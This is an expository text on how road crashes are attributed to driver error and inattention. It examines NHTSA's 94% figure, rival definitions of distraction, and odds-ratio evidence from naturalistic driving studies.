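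The investigators treated each crash as a chain of events, following a scheme K. Perchonok proposed in 1972. They first noted what the vehicle was doing beforehand, such as going straight or rounding a bend. Next they identified the "critical event" that made the crash imminent, such as a car leaving its lane. Then they chose the "critical reason", which was the immediate reason for that event and often the last failure in the chain. They normally chose one per crash. They also listed other factors that were present, such as rain, fatigue or worn tyres, but did not judge whether these had contributed.

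The famous 94% figure appears in NHTSA's two-page summary, *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015). Investigators assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes (±2.2 percentage points), to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%. The critical reason was unknown in the remaining 2%.

NHTSA divides the drivers' errors by type:

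| Type of error | Share of crashes coded to a driver | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 41% | Failing to look properly, distraction, daydreaming |
| Decision | 33% | Driving too fast for the conditions, misjudging a gap |
| Performance | 11% | Oversteering in response to a skid, poor steering |
| Non-performance | 7% | Falling asleep, having a heart attack |
| Other or unknown | 8% | |

Inattention is a type of recognition error, and its share of crashes depends heavily on what the word covers. In the detailed figures in the 2008 report, "inattention" means daydreaming and similar lapses, and accounts for only 3.2% of crashes coded to a driver. Adding distraction inside the car (10.7%) and outside it (3.8%) brings the total to 17.7%. The largest entry, at 20.3%, is "inadequate surveillance", which covers drivers who failed to look or who looked and did not see. Counting all of these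 drivers as inattentive raises the share to 38%, but some probably were not, since a driver can look carefully and still miss a motorcycle behind a windscreen pillar.

The survey classes sleep as a non-performance error because a sleeping driver is not performing the task. Sleep accounts for 3.2%, but this is surely too low for crashes in general. The survey stopped at midnight, so it missed the 2 am peak that Horne and Reyner found. The code also applies only to drivers who were actually asleep, so a drowsy driver who braked late would appear under some other error. The published list of critical reasons has no entry for alcohol, so a drunk driver who misjudged a gap would presumably be coded for the misjudgment.

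### Coding the glance at the navigation screen

An investigator in the US survey would probably have coded the earlier example, in which a driver glanced at a navigation screen and hit the car ahead, as follows:

| Step | Following car | Leading car |
|---|---|---|
| Movement beforehand | Going straight | Slowing in its lane |
| Critical event | Slower or stopped vehicle ahead in the lane | Vehicle behind travelling faster |
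| Critical reason | Driver recognition error: internal distraction | Not coded to this vehicle |
| Other factors | Distraction, short following distance | Possibly none |

One of NHTSA's published cases is very similar. A 25-year-old man was leaving a motorway when his phone rang with an unusual sound. He told the caller he would ring back, then kept looking at the phone to work out why it had made that sound, and drove into the back of a lorry that had stopped for traffic. The investigators recorded internal distraction as the critical reason. They listed ten other entries for him, including fatigue, medication that slowed his reactions, congestion and an unfamiliar car. Some of the ten overlap with internal distraction.

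The driver in the navigation example could just as well have received the code "following too closely", which is a decision error, because the same glance would have done no harm with a gap of 2.5 seconds. An investigator has to pick one code, and NHTSA acknowledges that the choice can be subjective. The choice affects the split between recognition and decision errors but not the 94% total, because both count as driver errors. The total is therefore more reliable than the split, at least as a record of what investigators would write down.

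The coding does point to a possible remedy here, automatic braking. Treat and colleagues write that a cause they classed as human may call for a change to the car or the road. For inattention, they suggest radar warnings, automatic brakes and better brake lights.

NHTSA designed its survey with such devices in mind. In 36% of the crashes, the vehicle with the critical reason was turning at or crossing an intersection, which suggested systems that warn a driver who is about to run a signal. In another 22%, it ran off the edge of the road, which is relevant to the value of electronic stability control, and in 11% it crossed a lane line, which is relevant to lane-departure warnings.

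But these are critical events, and an engineer can use them without knowing the critical reasons. An automatic brake has to detect a stationary lorry and stop in time whether the driver is texting, dozing or looking at the scenery. The reason matters more to someone designing a phone lock or a campaign against texting, who would find the detailed codes useful but not the 94% total.

### How one reason per crash favours the driver

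Three of NHTSA's examples show how investigators chose between a driver and something else.

In one case, a woman tried to overtake a minivan on a wet, uphill bend and lost control of her pickup. Both rear tyres were nearly bald, with 1/32 of an inch (0.8 mm) of tread, and she said she had felt the back of the vehicle slip. NHTSA uses the case to illustrate a vehicle deficiency, but the critical reason was a driver's decision error, driving too fast for heavy rain. With sound tyres, she might well have kept control at the same speed. If so, the tyres, like her speed, would pass the counterfactual test.

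In another case, a 73-year-old woman turned left into the path of a car hidden from her by a truck. The investigators assigned the critical reason to her, for turning with an obstructed view.

The exception involved a driver who went through a stop sign that leaves and branches had completely covered. She had looked for a sign or signal and seen none. The investigators chose the defective sign as the critical reason, although she had been thinking about an appointment and they recorded inattention as a factor. They evidently did not blame drivers automatically. But a driver can respond to rain, worn tyres or a blocked view by slowing down or waiting, so when investigators can choose only one reason, they tend to choose the driver's failure to respond over those conditions.

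The Indiana results show roughly how much this matters. The Indiana team could name more than one kind of cause per crash, and it found at least a probable human cause in 92.6% of crashes, a road cause in 33.8% and a vehicle cause in 12.6%. If it had been limited to one kind per crash and had chosen the human one whenever it was at least probable, the human share would have stayed at 92.6%, but roads and vehicles together would have made up at most 7.4%, which is close to the national survey's result. If it had chosen the road whenever a road factor was at least probable, the same evidence would have given a human share of at most 66%.

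The single code therefore raises the driver's share mainly by leaving out the other causes. In the Indiana table, human factors make up two-thirds of the entries in the middle column (92.6 out of 139). Under a rule that always selects the driver over other causes, they would make up more than nine-tenths.

The national survey's lists of other factors fit this account, though they do not prove it. Investigators noted a road-related factor, usually a wet or slippery surface, for 16.3% of vehicles, and a defect or similar problem for 6.8%. Some of those wet roads will have played no part in the crash, and nobody judged which ones did. The percentages therefore can't be used as competing estimates of what caused the crashes.

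The survey probably also missed some vehicle faults. According to NHTSA's 2015 summary, investigators examined vehicles only from the outside, so the faults they cited were mostly visible ones, such as bad tyres. In the Indiana study, specialists who inspected cars in a garage found probable vehicle factors in 12.6% of crashes, compared with 9.1% for technicians at the roadside. Cars also became more reliable between the 1970s and the 2000s, so part of the drop to 2% may be real, but how much cannot be measured from a survey without proper inspections.

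NHTSA acknowledged most of this. The 2008 report warns that the critical reason "should not be interpreted as the cause of the crash". The 2015 summary repeats the warning and adds that investigators did not intend to blame drivers by assigning the critical reason to them.

### From "critical reason" to "due to human error"

A US government website later stated, without the warning, that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error".

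"Due to" presents the critical reason as the cause, a reading NHTSA had ruled out. "Serious" is also doubtful, because NHTSA calculated the 94% for all the crashes in the survey. All were serious enough for a tow truck, but only about a fifth killed or badly injured anyone. *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey Data Book* (Singh, 2008) reports that, after weighting, 1.9% of the crashes were fatal, 18.5% had an incapacitating injury as their worst outcome, and 21.3% injured nobody.

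The misreading can affect policy. A resident of Maine attached NHTSA's 2015 summary to testimony he sent the state legislature in favour of a bill. He wrote that drivers cause 94% of accidents and mechanical failure only 2%, and that no data suggest vehicle safety inspections make roads safer. He may be right about inspections, but according to the summary, the investigators had not inspected the vehicles in detail.

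A publication of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, quotes the older study more carefully. It reports that human factors caused nearly 93% of the Indiana crashes "in some part", but it applies this figure to more than 2,000 crashes. The figure comes from the 420 crashes that the specialists investigated.

In 2022 Jennifer Homendy, as chair of the NTSB, publicly objected to the government's use of the 94% figure, arguing that it was misleading and relieved everyone but drivers of responsibility for road safety. NHTSA's own documents show that her complaint about the wording was justified. It is harder to show that the figure made road builders or carmakers less careful. NHTSA collected the data largely to help develop safer vehicles, and an official who believes that drivers err constantly could decide to build roads that make errors less harmful. Still, the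 Maine testimony is an example of what she feared, and critics who hold that roads and vehicles produce many of these errors have another objection to ending the analysis at the driver's last error.

The psychologist David Shinar helped to produce the 90% idea as a member of the Indiana team, and he is one of its sharper critics. Shinar (2019), in *Crash causes, countermeasures, and safety policy implications*, writes that the study "cemented some false assumptions" which stand in the way of effective safety policy. He says the belief that human error accounts for about 90% of crashes results from a threshold. The Indiana report shows how much a threshold can affect the count. The team held drivers to a standard of good defensive driving, which many people fall below on an uneventful trip to the shops.

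In the lecture slides *Crash causation countermeasures and policy*, Shinar (2019) defines a cause by the counterfactual test and adds that the assessment depends on who is asked and what counts as normal. On that definition, the Indiana percentages show how often a better driver would have prevented a crash. They do not show that the driver's error mattered more than the bend or the brakes, since either may also pass the test.

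Despite his criticism, Shinar has not given up on causes. Like Hauer, he wants research that leads to prevention, and he recommends the Safe System approach, in which road designers, carmakers and others share responsibility for safety with drivers. Researchers have not settled how much detailed causation studies contribute to prevention. The journal editorial *Crash causation, countermeasures, and policy* (2024) still asks whether such studies are helpful and whether the need to understand causation can be defended. NHTSA has kept the method, and in its later study of fatal crashes involving medium-sized trucks it again set out to identify the critical reason for each critical event.

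That is reasonable if the agency wants to know where to intervene, but it cannot infer from the percentages how many crashes an intervention would prevent. Treat and colleagues cautioned that removing a factor they had blamed for a given share of crashes would not necessarily eliminate that share. Investigators who know that a crash happened tend to overestimate how predictable and avoidable it was. A remedy can also fail or introduce new errors, which is one reason the 94% figure cannot establish that automated cars would prevent 94% of crashes.

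## The view that inattention is a state of the driver's mind

Inattention makes up between 3.2% and 38% of the driver errors in the US national survey, depending on what the word covers. Many psychologists who study driving see this as a failure to define terms. In their view, inattention is a condition of the driver's mind, and investigators must agree on the possible conditions before they can count them. Hanowski (2011), in *Towards Developing a US-EU Common Distracted Driving Taxonomy*, gives the example of daydreaming, which some studies count as distraction and others do not. This inconsistency can make the studies impossible to compare and can lead to gross over- or underestimates of distraction's role in crashes.

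That argument is hard to dispute, but a shared definition is useful only if investigators can tell from the evidence whether a driver met it.

### Five forms of inattention

Michael Regan, Charlene Hallett and Craig Gordon published the best-known scheme in 2011. They define inattention as "insufficient or no attention to activities critical for safe driving" and divide it into five forms by cause. The examples below come from Hanowski's summary of their work.

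| Form | What brings it about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted attention | Something biological prevents the driver from detecting information | A tired driver's eyes close |
| Misprioritised attention | The driver concentrates on one part of driving and misses a more important one | A merging driver looks over one shoulder and hits the car in front, which is stopping |
| Neglected attention | The driver fails to attend to something, often because it is not expected | A driver crosses a railway without looking because trains hardly ever come |
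| Cursory attention | The driver checks too hurriedly | A driver takes a quick look over one shoulder and merges into another car |
| Diverted attention | The driver's attention moves to a competing activity | A driver sends a text message and runs off the road |

They call distraction "diverted attention". The competing activity can be part of driving, as when a driver looks at a low-fuel warning and hits the car in front. It is not obvious why they class this as diverted attention but the shoulder check as misprioritised attention, since both drivers were attending to a less urgent part of driving.

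Inattention is divided by its origin because the remedies differ. A ban on phones will not help a driver who has stopped looking for trains after hundreds of crossings without seeing one.

Drowsiness belongs mainly under restricted attention. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention*, an EEG study of partially automated driving, also includes in this category the fatigue that monotonous roads can cause in drivers who were alert when they set out. But Hanowski's project added a sixth form, "unsustained attention", for vigilance that fades during monotonous driving. A driver who becomes less alert on an empty motorway could therefore receive either label.

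Regan and his colleagues derived their forms of inattention from studies of crashes and near misses in which people judged afterwards whether the driver had been attentive. *Driver Distraction Using Visual-Based Sensors and Algorithms* (Fernández, Usamentiaga and colleagues, 2016) notes that this exposes the scheme to hindsight bias.

### Disagreements about distraction

Regan and his colleagues treat distraction as one kind of inattention, and so do Halin and colleagues, who consider it a mistake to use the two words as synonyms. Crash investigators have often treated them as separate categories, as in the Indiana study and the US national survey, where a driver reading a map would count as distracted but not as inattentive. Either convention is workable, but comparing an "inattention" figure from one with a figure from the other is misleading.

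Researchers also disagree about whether daydreaming counts as distraction. Regan and his colleagues define distraction as requiring a competing activity. *What Drives Distraction?* (Lee, Regan and Young, 2008) includes thoughts among such activities, alongside passengers and food, so on that reading a daydreaming driver is distracted.

The best reason for counting thoughts as distractions is that drivers can stop paying attention to the road while still looking at it. Lee and colleagues cite research in which drivers talking on a hands-free phone took about 0.3 seconds longer to respond to events such as a car braking ahead. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 4 metres in that time. However, many definitions require an object or event that triggers the distraction, and a daydream may not have one. Including daydreams also makes distraction far more common. In *Mind wandering during everyday driving*,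 all 502 drivers who completed a questionnaire reported that their minds wandered at least some of the time.

Engström, Monk and colleagues (2013) propose a rival scheme in *A conceptual framework and taxonomy for understanding and categorizing driver inattention*. Regan, Lee and Hanowski were among the twelve authors, so the camps overlap. The paper divides inattention into insufficient attention, where the driver applies too little, and misdirected attention, where it goes to the wrong activities. It defines both as a mismatch between the attention a driver gives and the attention the situation demands, and avoids calling either a failure by the driver. Engström and colleagues hope this will reduce the problems of blame and hindsight.

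The two schemes can classify the same glance differently. Suppose a driver on a straight, empty road looks at the radio for a second. Regan and his colleagues define distraction as a diversion of attention that "may result in" too little attention to driving, so this glance could qualify even if enough attention remained. That is hard to reconcile with their claim that distraction is a form of inattention. Engström and colleagues avoid the problem. *Temporal Dashboard Gaze Variance (TDGV) Changes for Measuring Cognitive Distraction While Driving* quotes a definition from their report under which a driver is distracted only if the attention left for driving does "not match the demands" of driving safely. On the empty road it probably does match them, so the glance would not count as distraction. To apply this definition, however, investigators must work out how much attention the road required.

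Lee and colleagues focus less on classifying the driver's state than on how the driver got into it. They describe distraction as a breakdown in how drivers control their attention over time. Their example is Sam, an imaginary driver who starts choosing a playlist as he drives out of a city. A car cuts in ahead of him. He slows a little, goes back to scrolling, overshoots the playlist he wants and keeps looking for it. The car ahead brakes, and he hits it.

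A camera would show Sam looking at a music player, but Lee and colleagues identify failures on several timescales. Reading the list took his eyes off the road for a moment. He kept reading after the gap ahead had shrunk, and he had already decided to choose music in city traffic. Lee and colleagues consider these equally valid explanations that call for different remedies. For example, a display that drivers can read at a glance would shorten each look but would not stop anyone from starting the task at a bad time.

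Their account also explains why the habit persists. Peripheral vision is good enough to keep a car in its lane, and the car ahead seldom brakes hard, so drivers who look away usually find that it does no harm. But the account has no natural stopping point. Sam's decision had causes of its own, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst can extend such a causal sequence arbitrarily far.

### The workshop on 55 definitions

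Toyota's safety research centre tried to settle the matter by bringing 21 specialists together. *Towards Operationalizing Driver Distraction*, by Foley, Young and colleagues, describes how the organisers searched the literature in English, Japanese and French and found 55 published definitions of driver distraction. They then wrote 27 questions on which these definitions differed, such as whether distraction must have a trigger, which about half the definitions required.

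Sixteen of the specialists answered the questions before the workshop, and no definition matched all the majority answers. The organisers therefore scored each definition on every question, from +2 for explicit agreement with a two-thirds majority to −2 for explicit disagreement. They took the two highest-scoring definitions to the workshop, where everyone eventually accepted the one by Regan and his colleagues.

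There was less agreement on what distraction includes. In the questionnaire, all the respondents included phone calls, 79% included daydreaming, and the same share included cases in which a driver looked but did not see. Only 21% included drowsiness. These percentages correspond to 14 answers, so apparently 11 people included daydreaming and 3 did not.

At the workshop, the specialists agreed to exclude drowsiness, alcohol, drugs and other conditions that alter a driver's ability to process information. They also defined attention. Earlier authors had mostly not done so, as Young (2012) had complained in *Cognitive Distraction While Driving*. The workshop's definition refers to brain networks that select information, resolve conflicts between possible responses and keep a person alert.

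The workshop's definitions do not settle how much attention is enough. Under them, a driver gives insufficient attention if, for example, they are slow to recognise information they need, and safe driving means operating a vehicle "in a reasonable and expected manner". Neither statement gives an investigator an amount to compare with what a driver did. Foley and colleagues left it to later work to test whether the definitions could be used to analyse recordings of real driving.

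### Applying the schemes to real crashes

In Hanowski's project, which included Regan, researchers watched videos from naturalistic driving studies and tried to assign each event to one of the five forms.

One video shows two cars leaving a highway, one behind the other. As they approach a yield sign, the following driver looks over one shoulder for traffic, sees none and continues, but the car ahead has stopped. The researchers could not tell from the video which kind of inattention this was. It almost exactly matches the standard example of misprioritised attention, but it could also be neglected attention, if the driver expected the other car to keep going, or cursory attention, if the checks were hurried.

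Hanowski concluded that the forms overlap too much to guide coding. The project instead produced a list of nearly 50 behaviours, from texting to adjusting a hat, which analysts record if they occur between five seconds before the start of an event and one second after it. The list even includes checking a mirror, as "driving-related inattention to forward roadway". It also has a code for a driver whose mind is not on driving, but only as a placeholder, because video may not show this. Radwin, Lee and Akkas (2017) make the same point about video in *Driver Movement Patterns Indicate Distraction and Engagement*.

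In-depth investigators can also interview people and examine vehicles, but they can still lack the evidence they need. Researchers at Monash University in Australia applied the five forms to 856 crashes from 2000 to 2011 that each put at least one person in hospital. They could not code about 45% because they had too little information. In another 15%, the person they interviewed said the other driver was at fault without specifying whether inattention was involved.

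That left 340 crashes. The researchers found evidence of inattention in 57.6% of these and possible inattention in another 5.9%. NRSPP, an Australian road safety programme, gives the share caused by distraction as 15.9%. If none of the uncoded crashes involved inattention, its share of all 856 would be 23%, and if all of them did, it would be 83%. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is so wide that 57.6% is a poor estimate for serious crashes in general.

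Two other in-depth studies found less inattention but similar amounts of distraction:

| Crashes | Inattention | Distraction |
|---|---|---|
| Australia, 2000–2011: 340 serious crashes, out of 856 | 57.6%, plus 5.9% possible | 15.9% |
| South Australia, 2014–2018: 160 fatal and injury crashes, out of 186 | 31% | 14% |
| Norway, 2011–2015: all fatal crashes | Almost a third | Roughly 12% to 14% |

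Wundersitz (2019) reviewed investigators' case notes for the South Australian study, *Driver distraction and inattention in fatal and injury crashes*. The percentages come from a University of Adelaide summary (2022), *Distraction and inattention in fatal and injury crashes*, which attributes 2.5% of the crashes to mobile phones.

Much of the difference between the two Australian results probably comes from how the studies classified drunk and tired drivers. In the Monash study, restricted attention was one of the two most common forms of inattention, mainly because of intoxication and fatigue. The adapted scheme in *Uncovering driver distraction and inattention in fatal and injury crashes* (Wundersitz, 2021) has no such category, so a drunk driver would not count as inattentive merely for being drunk. It does include "unspecified" inattention, which is sensible for cases where the evidence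 shows that a driver missed something but not why.

The Norwegian figures come from *Inattention and distraction in fatal road crashes* (Sundfør and colleagues, 2019), which studied at-fault drivers of motor vehicles. The researchers screened only crash reports already coded for possible inattention. A crash with no evidence either way would probably not have been counted as involving inattention, whereas the Monash researchers set such crashes aside. This would make the Norwegian share lower even if drivers in both countries behaved identically.

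Phones contributed to only 2% to 4% of the Norwegian fatal crashes, and other distractions to about 10%. In about a third of the crashes involving inattention, a vehicle hit a pedestrian. The driver had typically noticed the pedestrian too late. It was also typical for a driver not to check a blind spot or behind something that blocked the view. Sagberg, Høye and Sundfør (2016) called their earlier report on these crashes *«I didn't see him»*.

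### Looking without seeing

A driver who says this may still have looked in the right direction. Researchers call it a "looked but failed to see" crash when a driver looks towards another road user but does not notice them. In a typical case, a car pulls out of a side road into the path of a motorcycle. According to *Drivers' Visual Search Behavior Toward Vulnerable Road Users at Junctions*, the drivers usually report that they checked carefully. They may be telling the truth, but they also have a motive to say so. *The illusion of absence* raises the same problem about drivers who claim that someone appeared out of nowhere.

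Simulators allow researchers to check where drivers looked. Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, sat people in a real car inside a projection dome and had them drive up to a crossroads as vehicles approached from the left and right. On some trials the screen went blank as the driver reached the junction, and the driver then had to name the approaching vehicles and point to where they had been. In one experiment, 30 drivers took 270 of these tests in total with two vehicles approaching. They failed to report one of the vehicles 20 times, and 14 of the unreported vehicles were motorcycles.

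Robbins and colleagues ran two more experiments, testing drivers as they decided to pull out. Across all three experiments, drivers failed to report motorcycles 13% to 18% of the time, often after looking directly at them.

The usual explanation is that the driver's eyes landed on the motorcycle but the brain did not process it. People can miss large changes in a scene. In *Change blindness in simulated driving in individuals with homonymous visual field loss*, researchers altered the scene at a junction while the driver was looking the other way, and even some drivers with normal vision failed to notice. Drivers may also see a motorcycle but misjudge it, because smaller vehicles seem further away and likely to arrive later.

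Robbins and colleagues suggest that some drivers see the motorcycle and then forget it. The time drivers spent looking at it did not predict whether they would report it. They were less likely to report it if they had made several head movements afterwards, which suggests that new information had displaced the motorcycle from short-term memory. If so, a driver who keeps checking both directions could be more likely to forget what was there. The evidence is still limited, because the drivers in the first experiment had an average age of about 21 and failing to report a vehicle in a test is not the same as driving into it. Chapman, Orhan and Moore have since developed the memory explanation further in *Short term memory and peripheral vision at junctions*.

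These cases fit the five forms badly. Regan and his colleagues classify change blindness as restricted attention, and a driver's failure to look for motorcycles because he doesn't expect them as neglected attention. But a driver who saw the motorcycle and then forgot it had attended to it. *Six ways of failing to see (and why the differences matter)* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes six ways in which people might fail to see something they look at, and discusses how experiments could separate them. A police officer who enters "failed to look properly" on a form cannot tell which one occurred.

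### Asking injured drivers what they were thinking

The only direct evidence that a driver was daydreaming is usually what the driver says. Researchers at Bordeaux University Hospital in France therefore studied mind wandering, meaning thoughts unrelated to the task at hand, by interviewing people in the emergency department soon after their crashes.

*The Increased Risk of Road Crashes in Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)* (El Farouki, Lagarde and colleagues, 2014) describes how interviewers asked people, within 72 hours of their admission, what they had been thinking just before the crash. Each person had two chances to answer, to reduce errors of memory. Two researchers then decided together whether each thought was about driving. Participants also rated how much the thought had distracted them, from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted thoughts unrelated to driving and rated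 5 or more as "internal distraction".

The researchers compared people who were responsible for their crashes with people who were not. People who crash through no fault of their own roughly represent ordinary road users, so if mind wandering is harmless, it should be equally common in both groups. The researchers scored responsibility from six factors, including the road, the traffic and whether the person had obeyed the rules. They calculated the scores after the interviews, so the interviewers did not know who was responsible.

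Medical Xpress (2012) reports the main result from this sample. Highly distracting thoughts preceded the crash for 78 of 453 responsible participants (17%) and 43 of 502 who were not responsible (9%). An odds ratio expresses the difference as one number:

odds ratio = (78 / 375) / (43 / 459) ≈ 2.2

The odds of having had such a thought were about twice as high among those responsible. El Farouki and colleagues found a similar odds ratio of 2.38 in a smaller group from the sample, after adjusting for alcohol, lack of sleep and other differences.

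The interviewers did not know who was responsible, but the participants often had a good idea. Someone who has just caused a crash may search for an explanation and settle on a thought they would otherwise have forgotten, or overrate how distracting it was.

Gil-Jardiné, Née and colleagues (2017), in *The distracted mind on the wheel*, tried to address this with 954 new participants. They asked about the moments before the crash and also about how much people's minds wandered in daily life, for instance while reading. Disturbing thoughts before the crash were again associated with responsibility for it (adjusted odds ratio 2.51, 95% confidence interval 1.64 to 3.83), as was a general tendency to mind wandering (1.62, 1.22 to 2.16).

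The finding about daily life makes a real effect more plausible, because people have less reason to adjust their account of how they read a book. But the researchers also asked about daily life after the crash, so people who blamed a daydream may have been readier to describe themselves as daydreamers. Only a third of the participants had been in cars, and most of the rest were cyclists or motorcyclists. El Farouki and colleagues found external distractions more common among responsible participants, while Gil-Jardiné and colleagues found no significant difference in their sample.

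Gil-Jardiné and colleagues suggest that mind wandering might account for around 10% of crashes. Their figures allow a rough check with the formula used earlier for alcohol. If disturbing thoughts multiply the risk of causing a crash by 2.51, they account for 60% of the crashes caused by people who have them. Since 20% of the responsible participants reported such a thought, disturbing thoughts would account for 12% of the crashes in that group, provided that the thoughts caused the extra risk.

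Milder mind wandering was not associated with responsibility for crashes, and it is very common. In the simulator experiment *Multimodal Physiological Assessment of Attentional States and Driving Styles in Simulated Driving*, the rate of mind wandering was 36% among safe drivers and 49% among risky ones. If drivers' minds wander 40% of the time, about 40% of crashes will happen to drivers whose minds are wandering, even if mind wandering has no effect on crash risk.

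## The view that inattention is measured by added crash risk

Anything drivers do often, such as eating or talking to passengers, will precede some crashes by chance. Epidemiologists handle this problem by comparing people who have a disease with people who don't. The evidence against smoking, for example, is that people with lung cancer smoke more than people without it. In the same way, a behaviour matters to road safety to the extent that it is more common before crashes than in ordinary driving. Researchers who take this view do not need to know what a driver was thinking, or which failure came last before the crash.

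Measuring added crash risk requires a record of ordinary driving, and police files contain only crashes. Naturalistic driving studies provide that record because their cameras run on every trip. Researchers can watch the seconds before each crash and then draw baseline segments, which are short samples from the thousands of hours of driving without a crash. Engineers also use such recordings to build simulated human drivers for comparison with automated ones.

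### The odds ratio and the attributable fraction

Suppose researchers check 100 crashes and 1,000 baseline segments to see whether the driver was eating. The figures are invented.

| | Eating | Not eating |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 20 | 80 |
| Baseline segments | 100 | 900 |

The odds ratio compares the two rows:

odds ratio (OR) = (20 / 80) / (100 / 900) = 2.25

An odds ratio of 1 would mean that eating was no more common before crashes than at other times. Because a crash in any given few seconds is very rare, the odds ratio is almost the same as the risk ratio. Drivers here are therefore about 2.25 times as likely to crash when they are eating as when they are not.

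The attributable fraction is the share of all crashes that would not have happened without the behaviour. It is the earlier formula for alcohol, multiplied by p, the share of crashes in which the behaviour was present:

attributable fraction = p × (1 − 1/OR) = 0.20 × (1 − 1/2.25) ≈ 0.11

Counting the crashes directly gives the same answer. If eating were harmless, the crashes would include one eating driver for every nine others, as the baseline does, so there would be about 9 crashes with eating alongside the 80 without it. There were 20, so eating accounts for the other 11. But nobody can tell which 11 they were, and the calculation is right only if eating itself causes all the extra risk.

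### The 100-Car study

Neale, Dingus and colleagues describe the first large study of this kind in *An Overview of the 100-Car Naturalistic Study and Findings*. Researchers at Virginia Tech fitted cameras, radar and other sensors to 100 cars in and around Washington, DC, and recorded each for 12 to 13 months. The cars were driven about 2 million miles (3.2 million km) by 241 people. To capture more crashes, the team recruited extra drivers under 25 and people who drove more than average.

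The cars had 82 crashes, 69 of them with complete data, and 761 near-crashes, in which somebody had to brake or swerve hard. A "crash" was any measurable contact. Of the 69, 36 were light contacts or tyre strikes, and only 12 were reported to police.

Neale and colleagues found inattention in 78% of the crashes and 65% of the near-crashes. They cautioned that they had not yet accounted for how often drivers were inattentive at other times. Meiring and Myburgh (2015) were less careful in *A Review of Intelligent Driving Style Analysis Systems*, calling these crashes and near-crashes the "direct effect" of driver inattention and applying the 78% to all 82 crashes.

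The researchers counted four things as inattention: doing something unrelated to driving, drowsiness, glances at nothing in particular, and "driving-related inattention to the forward roadway", which meant checking a mirror or a blind spot. They added the last category after watching recordings of drivers who were plainly attending to their driving but looked the wrong way at a bad moment. The category describes those events well enough, but drivers are supposed to check their mirrors, and if every such check counts as inattention, almost all driving will include some.

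### What the baseline segments changed

In *The Impact of Driver Inattention on Near-Crash/Crash Risk*, Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006) supplied the missing comparison with ordinary driving. They sampled about 20,000 six-second segments from the same cars and found at least one of the four kinds of inattention in 73% of them.

Inattention was only slightly more common before crashes (78%) than in ordinary driving, and it was less common before near-crashes (65%). These shares give crude odds ratios of about 1.3 for crashes and 0.7 for near-crashes. Taken literally, a ratio of 0.7 would mean that inattention protects drivers from near-crashes.

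The category more likely combined behaviours with opposite effects. Klauer and colleagues therefore calculated separate odds ratios, using only the 49 crashes and 439 near-crashes that their analysts judged to be the recorded driver's fault. The odds ratio was 0.23 for glances at mirrors and windows totalling less than two seconds, and still only 0.45 for longer ones. They dropped these glances from their definition of inattention for the rest of the report.

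If a driver checks a mirror just as the car ahead brakes, and crashes as a result, the glance passes the counterfactual test for that crash. But drivers who are checking their mirrors crash less often than drivers who are not, so mirror checking isn't inattention by the standard of added risk. The glances may not be the reason these drivers crash less, since drivers who check their mirrors are probably more alert to begin with.

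The table gives some of the other results. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

| Behaviour | Odds ratio | Attributable share of crashes and near-crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching for a moving object | 8.82 (2.50 to 31.16) | 1.1% |
| Moderate to severe drowsiness | 4.24 (3.27 to 5.50) | 24.7% |
| Reading | 3.38 (1.74 to 6.54) | 2.9% |
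| Dialling a hand-held phone | 2.79 (1.60 to 4.87) | 3.6% |
| Talking or listening on a hand-held phone | 1.29 (0.93 to 1.80) | 3.6% |
| Having a passenger in the next seat | 0.50 (0.35 to 0.70) | None |

Reaching for a moving object is the most dangerous of these activities, but it has one of the smallest attributable shares because drivers rarely do it. Dialling and talking have the same attributable share because dialling is riskier but drivers spend much longer talking.

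Klauer and colleagues conclude that drowsiness and non-driving tasks together contribute to over 45% of crashes and near-crashes. That is far below 78% but probably still too high. To estimate how common complex tasks such as reading and dialling were, they divided the 49 segments that contained one by 2,273, a total that leaves out every segment with some other kind of inattention. This makes complex tasks look more common than they were. They appear to have treated drowsiness the same way. They counted drivers as drowsy in 4% of all baseline segments, which, with an odds ratio of 4.24, gives an attributable share of about 11%. That is less than half the published figure and much closer to the 9% of crashes in which the AAA Foundation later found a drowsy driver.

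The 73% does not describe an average driver. Each car supplied baseline segments in proportion to its share of the crashes, near-crashes and lesser incidents, so four cars with none supplied no segments. Two women, aged 18 and 41, had more than 450 events each and strongly influenced the baseline. Drivers with many inattention-related events were also inattentive more often in ordinary driving (the correlation was 0.72), so the baseline probably contains more inattention than the group's driving as a whole. This sampling is an advantage for calculating odds ratios, though, because researchers largely compare accident-prone drivers with themselves rather than with more careful people.

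### A larger study without near-crashes

Ten years later, there were enough recordings for *Driver crash risk factors and prevalence evaluation using naturalistic driving data* (Dingus, Guo and Hankey, 2016) to study crashes alone. The recordings came from the project with more than 3,500 volunteers that also supplied the AAA Foundation's 9% figure. The volunteers drove more than 35 million miles (56 million km) at six sites across the United States, according to Virginia Tech's *Researchers determine driver risks using large-scale, crash-only naturalistic database* (2016).

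The university describes the study's 905 crashes as higher-severity crashes involving injury or property damage, which makes them sound worse than they were. The AAA Foundation's *Prevalence of Drowsy-Driving Crashes*, which excludes 628 low-risk tyre strikes, describes the same number of crashes from this project as "severe, moderate, and minor".

Dingus and colleagues found error, impairment, fatigue or distraction in almost 90% of the crashes, and concluded that crash causation had "shifted dramatically in recent years". That figure does not clearly show a shift, because the Indiana team had found a probable human cause in 92.6% of crashes in the 1970s, although the two studies define their categories differently. The 90% is also a raw share, with the same weakness as the 78% from the 100-Car study.

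For distraction, the comparison is possible. Cvahte Ojstersek and Topolsek (2019), in *Eye tracking use in researching driver distraction*, report that drivers in the study were distracted in the six seconds before 68.3% of the crashes. The paper itself, as quoted in Mental Floss' *Scientists identify most dangerous driving distractions*, states that drivers engage in distracting activities more than 50% of the time and that this doubles their crash risk. A baseline share of 52% fits both statements:

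OR = (0.683 / 0.317) / (0.52 / 0.48) ≈ 2.0

attributable fraction = 0.683 × (1 − 1/2.0) ≈ 0.34

Distraction therefore accounts for about a third of the crashes, half the raw share. In another third, the driver was distracted but would have crashed anyway. The estimate for crashes due to distraction is close to NHTSA's 29%, which also comes from recordings of everyday driving.

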